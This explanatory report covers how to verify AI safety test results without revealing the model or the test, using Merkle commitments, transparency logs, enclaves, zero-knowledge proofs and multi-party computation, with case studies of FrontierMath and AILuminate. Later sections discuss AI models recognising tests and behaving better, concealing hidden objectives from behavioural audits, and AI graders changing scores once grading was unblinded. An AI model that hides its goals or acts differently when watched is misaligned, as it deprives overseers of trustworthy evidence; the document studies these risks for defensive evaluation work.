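With a single code for the whole document, the group can prove what was in the test only by revealing all of it. A Merkle tree lets the group publish one retired question and prove that it was in the test, while keeping the other 499 hidden.

The group gives each question its own random number and computes a separate code for it, called a "leaf" of the tree. It adds 12 blanks to the 500 questions to make 512, so that the leaves pair off evenly. It then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, reducing them to 256 codes, then 128, and so on until, after nine rounds, one code remains. The group publishes this code, the root, before the test. Changing a single word in any question would change its leaf and every code above it, including the root.

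To open question 137, the group publishes the question with its random number and nine other codes. The checker computes the code for question 137 herself and combines it with the nine codes in order:

| Step | The checker has the code for | The group supplies the code for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question 137 | Question 138 |
| 2 | 137–138 | 139–140 |
| 3 | 137–140 | 141–144 |
| 4 | 137–144 | 129–136 |
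| 5 | 129–144 | 145–160 |
| 6 | 129–160 | 161–192 |
| 7 | 129–192 | 193–256 |
| 8 | 129–256 | 1–128 |
| 9 | 1–256 | 257–512 |

After the ninth step she has a single code covering all 512 leaves. If it matches the published root, question 137 was in the test from the start. The nine codes total 9 × 32 = 288 bytes, and they reveal nothing about the other questions because each of those has its own random number.

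If nobody can see what is in the 12 blanks, the group could hide 12 spare questions there and later swap them for 12 that a member failed. The group should therefore fill the blanks with a publicly known word and open them on the first day.

The tree also lets an auditor check a sample. Suppose the group swapped 30 questions after publishing the root. An auditor who has the transcript of C's test picks 20 positions at random and asks the group to open them. She has about a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one swapped question, for which the group can't produce a valid opening. With 50 positions the chance rises to about 96 per cent. The auditor or a public lottery should choose the positions, because if the group chose them it would avoid the questions it had swapped.

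### Append-only logs and Certificate Transparency

The codes need to be published somewhere the group can't secretly replace them. A group that runs its own append-only log can still rewrite it, a problem already dealt with on the web at a very large scale.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates, including one that let them impersonate Google's websites to users in Iran. Google had no list where it could check for certificates issued in its name. Its engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, described in the technical specifications RFC 6962 (2013) and RFC 9162 (2021). Authorities send their certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates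 without proof that this was done. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, reports that the system protects billions of certificates.

Each log is a Merkle tree whose leaves are the entries in order of arrival. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root. An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log, and works the same way as the opening of question 137.

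A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries last month and has eight now. The new root is the hash of two codes joined together, one for entries 1 to 4 and one for entries 5 to 8. The first is last month's root, so an outsider who saved it needs only the code for entries 5 to 8 to compute the new root herself. If the operator has altered entry 3 since then, her result won't match the operator's. These proofs stay small as the log grows. According to research that *Right to History* cites, a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

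However, an operator can keep two logs. It could show a journalist a log in which the pass mark was always 450 and show the regulator one in which it was always 475. Each log would pass every consistency check, because the operator has only appended entries to it. The journalist and the regulator can detect the deception only by comparing roots, and both specifications leave open how to do this.

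One solution is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only if it is consistent with the last. The example group might ask a university library, a newspaper, a regulator and a rival developer to do this, and outsiders would accept a root only if at least three of the four had signed it. To maintain two conflicting logs, the group would need at least two witnesses to sign both. Witnesses see only codes, so they learn nothing about the questions, and the work takes very little effort.

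Researchers have begun to propose such logs for AI. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one in the style of Certificate Transparency for agencies that use a model to assess grant applications. Applicants could check that the agency used the approved model, grading scheme and prompt without seeing the model itself. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) would instead put commitments to AI benchmarks on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The paper also reports that AI graders changed some of their scores once the grading was no longer blind, so it recommends fixing the results before anyone reveals more. A blockchain removes the need to choose witnesses, but a group that publishes a handful of entries each quarter can get most of the benefit from a log with a few good witnesses.

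A log doesn't check whether its entries are true or sensible, so committing to a badly designed test doesn't improve it. DigiNotar's false certificates would have gone into the log like any others, and somebody at Google would still have had to look for them.

### What can go wrong, and how it shows

A group can make valid commitments and still cheat by committing to many tests and opening only the one with the best score. Suppose it draws 27 tests at random from a large pool of questions, and C's model would score 460 on average. Chance differences between the draws shift the score by about six questions either way, so the best of the 27 results would typically be about 472. If the tests also differ in difficulty, the best result will be higher still. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found one leading laboratory doing something similar with models,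 testing 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then publishing the top scorer.

Sequential numbering prevents this. If the charter allows one test per quarter and only numbered codes in the witnessed log count, a second code for the same quarter or a gap in the numbers is immediately visible. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) goes further in its plan for auditing AI research agents. Every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it, so abandoning an audit that is going badly gains nothing. The group also needs a run register, because numbering the tests doesn't show how often a member took each one.

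A group may also never open its commitment. The code alone looks respectable, and outsiders may forget to ask what it commits the group to. So the group should publish an opening date along with the code, and outsiders should treat a test as void if the group misses that date. The group can't publish questions that would help somebody build a weapon, but it can open them to a regulator on the same date. The group also needs a spare copy of the random numbers. If it loses them, it can't open the commitment, and outsiders can't tell whether the loss was an accident or an excuse. A trustee could hold the copy in a sealed file.

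Correcting a faulty test is harder to police, because there is often a good reason for it. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how common errors can be even when experts write the questions. In May 2026, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42 per cent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It gave the date, listed the numbers and kept the old version available. An outsider can check the percentage, since the 147 problems corrected or removed are 42 per cent of the original 350.

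*Don't Pick a Winner* contains a good example of an amendment. The researchers found a flaw in their measurements on earlier tests, so they amended the plan for their third test about 21 hours after freezing it, before anybody had read an answer or a score from that test. They published a separate code and time for the amendment, alongside the public originals, so that readers can judge the change for themselves. They also reported that one of their predictions had failed on one set of questions under the original rule.

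A correction made after the results are in deserves more suspicion. The example group should record in its log which question it is striking out and why, open that question with its nine codes, regrade every member's model and publish both the old and the new scores. The person who decides shouldn't know which models failed the question. If the group struck out 30 of the 40 questions C failed, outsiders would see 30 log entries dated after the test, all in C's favour.

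Commitments don't protect against leaks, since the code stays valid even if an employee emails the questions to C or C copies them when they arrive. Trask and colleagues note that testing through a developer's API gives the developer the questions in readable form. Contracts and promises not to record anything reduce the risk, but the tester still has to trust the developer, and questions can slip into training data by accident. They cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Running the test in an enclave avoids handing over the questions.

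Outsiders may be able to detect a leak when the group brings in new questions. If C's model scores 490 on the old test and 460 on a fresh one, luck is very unlikely to explain the drop. A harder test should lower the scores of A, B and D by a similar amount, so if they lose only two or three points each, C has probably seen the old questions. To make this comparison, the group has to keep some questions in reserve that no model has ever processed.

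### AILuminate's hidden prompts

The consortium MLCommons runs one of the best-documented hidden safety tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first full version, which has 12,000 hidden prompts for official testing and another 12,000 for practice. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime or self-harm. Some prompts are written as if by a user who asks for harmful material directly, and others as if by a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

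MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so a developer can estimate its official score without seeing an official prompt. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to replace old ones and look for signs that models have been trained on the test. According to the paper, a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, although MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls all the practice prompts public. After an official test, the developer gets a report of its grades but can't see which prompts its model failed.

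The grader is also secret. It combines several AI models, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which ones or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer with a copy of the grader could use it to filter its own model's answers and get a perfect score. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. According to the paper, the grader probably marks too many answers as unsafe.

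The pass marks are public, but most of them change over time. A model earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1 per cent of its answers are unsafe, which is 12 out of 12,000. The other grades depend on a reference score, which is the worse of the two scores achieved by the two best small models with fairly open weights. A model that gives unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time gets "Good" if the reference is also 1 per cent. If the reference later improves to 0.3 per cent, the same model gets "Poor". Changing the marks encourages progress, but a grade means little without the version number, which MLCommons requires companies to state.

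A developer may not train its model to refuse anything that resembles a test topic, or advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. The penalties are stricter than those in most voluntary schemes, and even an accidental breach can lead to a permanent ban. But none of the paper's main integrity rules requires MLCommons to publish a hash of its hidden prompts or its grader. Publishing a Merkle root for the prompts and a hash of the grader would let outsiders confirm later that neither had changed between two companies' tests, without revealing the prompts or the grader.

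MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results other than the official ones. This stops a company from advertising a flattering practice score, but it also stops a researcher from publishing a bad one. The online practice test uses the same private grader as the official test and, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, comes very close to the official result. A developer can therefore practise in private, improve its model and request the official test when it expects a good grade. A few months after the launch, MLCommons announced a policy that defines which systems it will test and gives their developers notice and a chance to practise. If MLCommons picks the systems, a developer can't avoid a bad grade by never requesting the test.

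### The FrontierMath affair

FrontierMath had a different problem before the errors became known. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and many people believed that no AI company could see its unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 per cent. Earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the previous four versions had not mentioned.

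In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided ordinary online editing tools to keep their problems from leaking. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said it had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on them. Several readers told Epoch to get that in writing. One contributor replied that a written agreement wouldn't reassure him much either, since nobody could check whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

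Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The post says the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, while Besiroglu had written that it prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, which Besiroglu says it did with some mathematicians.

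Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that this set already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout problems. According to Montti in Search Engine Journal, he also promised that Epoch would choose these problems at random from a larger set. Random choice matters because an unusually hard or easy selection would make the comparison with o3's first score meaningless.

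Withholding the solutions offers only partial protection. A company that has the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them, or train its model on similar ones. It can also benefit from a test without training on it. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a company with its own copy can test many experimental models and keep whichever methods raise the score, which rivals without a copy can't do. This tunes the final model to the test even if the problems were never in its training data.

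No evidence emerged in this exchange that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the late disclosure left outsiders unable to tell how much o3's score meant. A hash commitment would not have prevented this, since it can show that the problems haven't changed but not who has read them. The example group should publish an access list next to each hash, showing who has seen the questions or answers, when they saw them, and who paid for the test. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

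## Proving a result without handing over the model or the test

Once the group has finalized its test, somebody has to run it, but C won't hand over its weights and the group won't hand over its 500 questions. An outsider with access to neither wants to know whether C's published score of 460 is true.

Developers and testers each need something that the other has reason to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, and argue that current practice protects developers much better than testers. Testing through an API exposes the questions to the developer, so the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully hidden set. Testers also have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms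 can refuse to take part.

A neutral person who sees both the model and the test could vouch for the score, if both sides trusted that person. Enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation are technical ways to reduce the trust required. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists all three among the tools used by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data and models without seeing them.

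### How an enclave produces a score

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or alter it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys afterwards.

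The example group could use an enclave like this:

1. C and the group agree on a program that will run the test, and publish its source code.
2. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. C and the group each build the program from the source code and check that their hashes match the chip's. Each also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
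4. C encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them. The group does the same with its questions.
5. The program puts the 500 questions to the model, grades the answers and counts the safe ones.
6. The chip signs a second attestation containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The group publishes it, and the enclave shuts down.

An outsider can check the signature, compare the program's hash with the public source code, and compare the test's hash with the one the group published in December. If everything matches, this program gave this model a score of 460 on this test.

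The third step only works if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise, people can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which one, as Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals*. Not every outsider has to rebuild the program, since one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

### Attestable Audits and the OpenMined pilots

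For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version on Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). To fit it into the enclave, they compressed it to four bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, and again with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

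| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its price table that ratio is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, while the enclave roughly doubles the price. If the example group's 500 answers averaged 200 tokens each, this set-up would take about 15 hours and cost about $6, which is slow but affordable for a quarterly test of a small model.

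Compression is a more serious problem. The enclave can certify that the small model is a compressed copy of the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The copy answered noticeably fewer knowledge questions correctly, though it also had less room for text. A certified score for a compressed copy of C's model is therefore only an estimate of the score for the model C sells.

Newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 per cent for the slowdown from using them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone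 on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam that the student can't see in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested it with its own prompts, aimed at content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

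The pilot's technical report lists some gaps. Both sides should be able to inspect all the code, but a developer's code contains trade secrets. OpenMined's solution lets the developer black out parts of it, while software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as addition, that can't send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's code to allow this was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The test ran on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many.

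An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so AVERI was better protected against an accidental leak than against deliberate spying by Google. Using another company's cloud would help. The technical report shows that two organisations can keep their secrets during a test, but it gives no score for outsiders to check. If it had given one, an attestation could have covered the model's answers but not the grades, because AVERI's staff did the grading. A group that wants the score certified needs an automatic grader inside the enclave.

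### How a computation becomes a proof

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. C runs the model on its own computers and produces a file showing that the answers came from weights it had fixed beforehand. The file reveals nothing else about the weights.

Anyone can check a long calculation without repeating it. One example is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose C multiplies a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. Multiplying the second matrix by (3, 5) gives (45, 61), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (167, 379). Multiplying C's claimed result by (3, 5) should give the same numbers, but it gives (167, 384), so C's answer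 is wrong. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million.

A proof for a whole model extends the idea:

1. C publishes a hash commitment to its weights.
2. C turns every step of the model into equations between whole numbers. For operations that don't fit easily into equations, it uses a fixed table of inputs and outputs.
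3. C runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to the record.
4. C hashes everything it has committed to so far, and the hash determines the random numbers for the check. C therefore can't choose convenient ones.
5. C combines the equations into a much smaller set, which would almost certainly fail at the random numbers if any of the original equations were false.
6. C masks the values it has to reveal, so that they give away nothing about the weights. This step makes the proof zero-knowledge.

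*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs to test scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the prover. The researchers combined proofs for many inputs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness.

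The inputs in their method are public, which is a problem for a hidden test because C has to see the questions to make the proof. Bucknall and colleagues object that proposals of this kind protect the developer's secrets but not the tester's. The example group could get around this by having C commit to its weights before seeing the questions, and by retiring the questions after one use. It would then need 500 new questions every quarter.

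### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Proofs for language models used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A specialised system from 2024, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Even for small models, proofs can be slow without a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version, with only 16 tokens of text.

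The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. At that rate, 500 question-and-answer pairs of this length would take about 13 hours and cost $32. An outsider checking all 500 proofs would have to download about 70 gigabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) shrinks the proof for each part of a layer to under 4 kilobytes, but so far only for much smaller models.

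Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. He describes a competing system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token, at roughly 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. This would suit multiple-choice tests, and 500 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take a little over an hour. For longer answers, FlashProve has a looser check that can't detect whether an answer has been cut short. In a safety test, a developer could use this to remove the harmful part of an answer, which may come at the end.

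Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Models normally use rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly from one machine to another, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. C would therefore have to sell the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model its customers use.

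A faster approach is to check a random part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the full record for a model with 7 billion parameters took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same kind of computation. But the checker sees some of the weights and is less likely to catch an error. This might be good enough for an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but it wouldn't work for publication.

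### Splitting the secrets between computers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something together without showing one another their inputs. The classic example is the Millionaires' Problem, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances.

One way is to split each secret into random pieces. Suppose C's secret number is 7, the tester's is 5, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. C gives three computers the pieces 61, 80 and 66, which add up to 207, or 07. The tester gives them 12, 90 and 3, which add up to 105, or 05. Each computer adds its two pieces, and the results are 73, 70 and 69. These add up to 212, or 12, which is the correct sum of the two secrets, though no computer has seen the 7 or the 5.

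Multiplication is harder because the computers must exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 500 answers of 100 tokens would take almost six months. Later systems may be faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster to be practical for a quarterly test.

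PUMA also assumes that the computers follow the procedure and that no two of them pool their pieces. Guarding against computers that deviate from it takes more computation. This method gives outsiders less assurance than the others, because the participants can agree on a false score unless they also publish a proof. It is better suited to small calculations, such as adding up the number of security incidents at four developers without showing which had the most.

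| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The chip maker, the chip's security and the program inside | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | That the computers' owners don't collude |
| Who sees the questions | Only the tester | The tester and the developer | Only the tester |
| Model size reached | 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size unpublished) on a GPU | 400 billion parameters (FlashProve) | 7 billion parameters (PUMA) |
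| Time | Less than 5% above normal on a GPU, by Nvidia's figure | 41 to 50 times normal (Sable) | About five minutes per token (PUMA) |
| Money | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens on an ordinary processor; probably far less on a GPU | About $1.60 per 100,000 tokens (Sable) | No comparable price; three servers for the whole run |

A GPU enclave is the only one of these options that looks practical today for a hidden test. Zero-knowledge proofs are better for public or retired questions because they don't require anyone to trust the hardware.

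### Showing that the tested model is the one on sale

An AI developer could submit a cautious model for the test and sell a more compliant one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected the official emissions test and ran the cars differently on the road. A dishonest developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

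The published attestation includes a hash of the weights, which identifies the tested model without describing it. Customers also need evidence that their answers come from a model with the same hash. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the deployed model in an enclave too. The enclave looks up the audit in a public log, does not start if the hashes differ, and signs each answer together with the audit score. Microsoft already offers something similar for its own service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a user's message). *FlashProve-Next* (2026) would instead use proofs to tie each answer to a published commitment while keeping the weights hidden.

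Spot checks take fewer resources. An auditor with access to the weights can rerun a random sample of customers' requests and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. If C secretly used another model for 1 per cent of requests, and the auditor could always tell the models apart, 100 checks would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and 300 checks about 95 per cent. Someone without the weights can buy access through an ordinary account and ask questions similar to those in the test. If the model sold gives only 80 safe answers out of 100, luck is unlikely to explain the difference from 92 per cent, but it could easily explain a result of 89.

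All of this identifies a fixed set of weights, but developers change their products constantly. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, changes the hash even if it only corrects the model's spelling. The new hash shows that the model changed, but not whether it is still safe. An enclave could certify which training produced the new version, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. But knowing how C changed the model doesn't show how it would now score.

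C can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A model that could only describe a break-in may be able to carry one out once C connects it to a web browser and lets it run programs. New instructions, weaker filters or more time to reason can also matter. The group should hash the whole configuration, including the list of tools, and require a new test when an important part changes. The hash won't cover what a tool fetches from the internet, because nobody can specify that content in advance.

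### When a proven score still misleads

A proof that C's model gave 460 safe answers would be valid even if the questions were too easy. Only specialists can tell whether a question about pathogens is good. Publishing the subjects, some sample questions and the retired tests lets outside specialists judge the difficulty.

The tester may also fail to bring out what the model can do, which researchers call poor elicitation. The British institute, UK AISI, reports that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Enclaves could make this worse, because both sides approve the code beforehand and the tester can't freely try things out. After one outside audit, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The developer could help the testers practise on spare questions before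 the group fixes the real test. An enclave could also let testers examine a version of the model without safeguards, which developers are reluctant to hand over.

A hidden test stops C from preparing for the questions, but the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Even a perfect attestation would then record misleading answers. Testers can make this less likely by using tasks that resemble ordinary work, and they can check the model's reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. Neither method is certain to work.

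The enclaves can fail. In 2025 researchers published several attacks that tampered with a server's memory or monitored it. These generally required physical access to the machine, and some recovered keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. The cloud company has physical access, which is another reason to choose one that doesn't own the model. The group can also reject chips with outdated security software, and rerun a test if a flaw is later found in the chip it used.

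Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the test on chips from two manufacturers makes a score harder to forge but makes the weights and questions easier to steal. Suppose each kind of enclave has a 5 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the other. Forging a score requires breaking both, which has a 0.25 per cent chance of happening. Stealing the weights or the questions requires breaking only one, so the chance of that rises from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. The group might use two kinds of chip for a test it is about to retire, and one for a test it wants to keep using.

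### Can behavioural tests support the claims people make from them?

Seth and Sankarapu raise a more basic objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026). They argue that laws and policies increasingly assume there is evidence that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Behavioural tests only record what the model does. A model that hides its objective throughout the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, and an enclave would certify either record equally well.

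They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as how often a model shows a particular bias, or that it has some ability. For hidden objectives they want evidence from inside the model. They propose a voluntary trial in an enclave, using three methods:

- A probe is a simple program that tries to read off from the model's internal values whether, for example, a prompt asks for help with a bioweapon.
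- Activation patching alters parts of the model's internal calculation to find out which ones it needs in order to refuse.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether that training produced the mechanism.

An independent body would set minimum results in advance, and the tester would publish the outcome even if the method failed.

The argument holds for a model that never reveals its hidden objective in testing, but whether real models can manage this is an empirical question. If a model revealed its objective in 1 per cent of tests, and the tests were independent, 500 tests would detect it more than 99 per cent of the time, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such an objective. If the model recognised every test and hid its objective, even 10,000 tests would add no evidence. The paper cites research in which models distinguished tests from real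 use, so the worry is reasonable, but this doesn't show that they can do so reliably. "Cannot verify" is therefore right if verification means certainty, but too strong if it means showing that a hidden objective is unlikely.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the similar reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also accept probabilities. They answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. This is a good answer, because a rate of 1 per cent in the tests is weak evidence about situations that nobody thought to test.

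The paper's account of what governments demand is less well supported. It rests on 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and its authors checked four of them against the original text. California's SB 53, one of the main examples, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper distinguishes what a law requires from what an outsider could verify, but its title conflates the two.

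Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is open to a version of their own objection. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, such a probe flags about 10 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones. Probes also learn from examples already known to be deceptive, and a new kind of deception might look different inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and hope that three methods will be harder to fool than one. But the trial's example is the narrow claim that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, which ordinary tests can check fairly well, so success wouldn't show that the methods can rule out a hidden objective. They also expect that some of these methods won't yet work in enclaves for the largest models.

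Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. One member of the example group could help test this by training a hidden objective into a copy of its model and entering the copy in the quarterly test without telling the testers. If the test missed it, the group would know that a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objectives.

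## Giving outside people the access to check

A valid proof of C's score doesn't show whether the 500 questions were worth asking, or what C did after its model failed. To find out, somebody has to read the questions, emails and minutes and judge them. That person needs access the public doesn't have, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

### What a person can find out

A specialist who reads the questions can judge whether they are hard enough and what is missing. If the test has no questions on a kind of hacking that all four models are known to be good at, the minutes may show who wanted to leave it out.

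An outside checker can learn whether members act on warnings by following one from start to finish. Suppose member B told the group on 3 May that a certain prompt got past its safeguards. The checker asks members A, C and D when they received the warning, who read it and what they changed, and then tries the prompt herself. The group's statistics would count the warning as shared even if nobody had read it.

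The checker can also find out whether the group applies its rules to its strongest member. The example group suspended D for a late report, but it would lose 60 per cent of its budget if A left. She can list every deadline of the year and see whether A missed one too. Outsiders without her access might notice that A's score appeared late, but they wouldn't know that the directors had granted A an extension by telephone and refused one to D.

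### Auditors, evaluators, governments and observers

An auditor comes for a limited time, compares the records with a rule or a claim, and signs an opinion. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months or years with access like an employee's. Government testers work for a public body, such as UK AISI. A board observer attends the group's board meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote.

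| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Records, documents and interviews | Weak if the group chooses and pays | Usually a short opinion, with the evidence kept private | A fee, plus staff time |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff | Depends on funding, and on not growing too close to colleagues | Depends on the contract | Several full-time experts, plus computing |
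| Government tester | Models before release, sometimes with classified tests | No commercial tie, but possible political pressure | The government decides | Taxpayers pay |
| Board observer | Meetings and papers, but not models | Depends on who appoints the observer | Usually very limited | A few days a year |

An outside observer at board meetings is the cheapest form of access and may be the best placed to notice favours to A, because the board decides on penalties. But if the directors settle A's case before the meeting, the observer will see only a unanimous vote.

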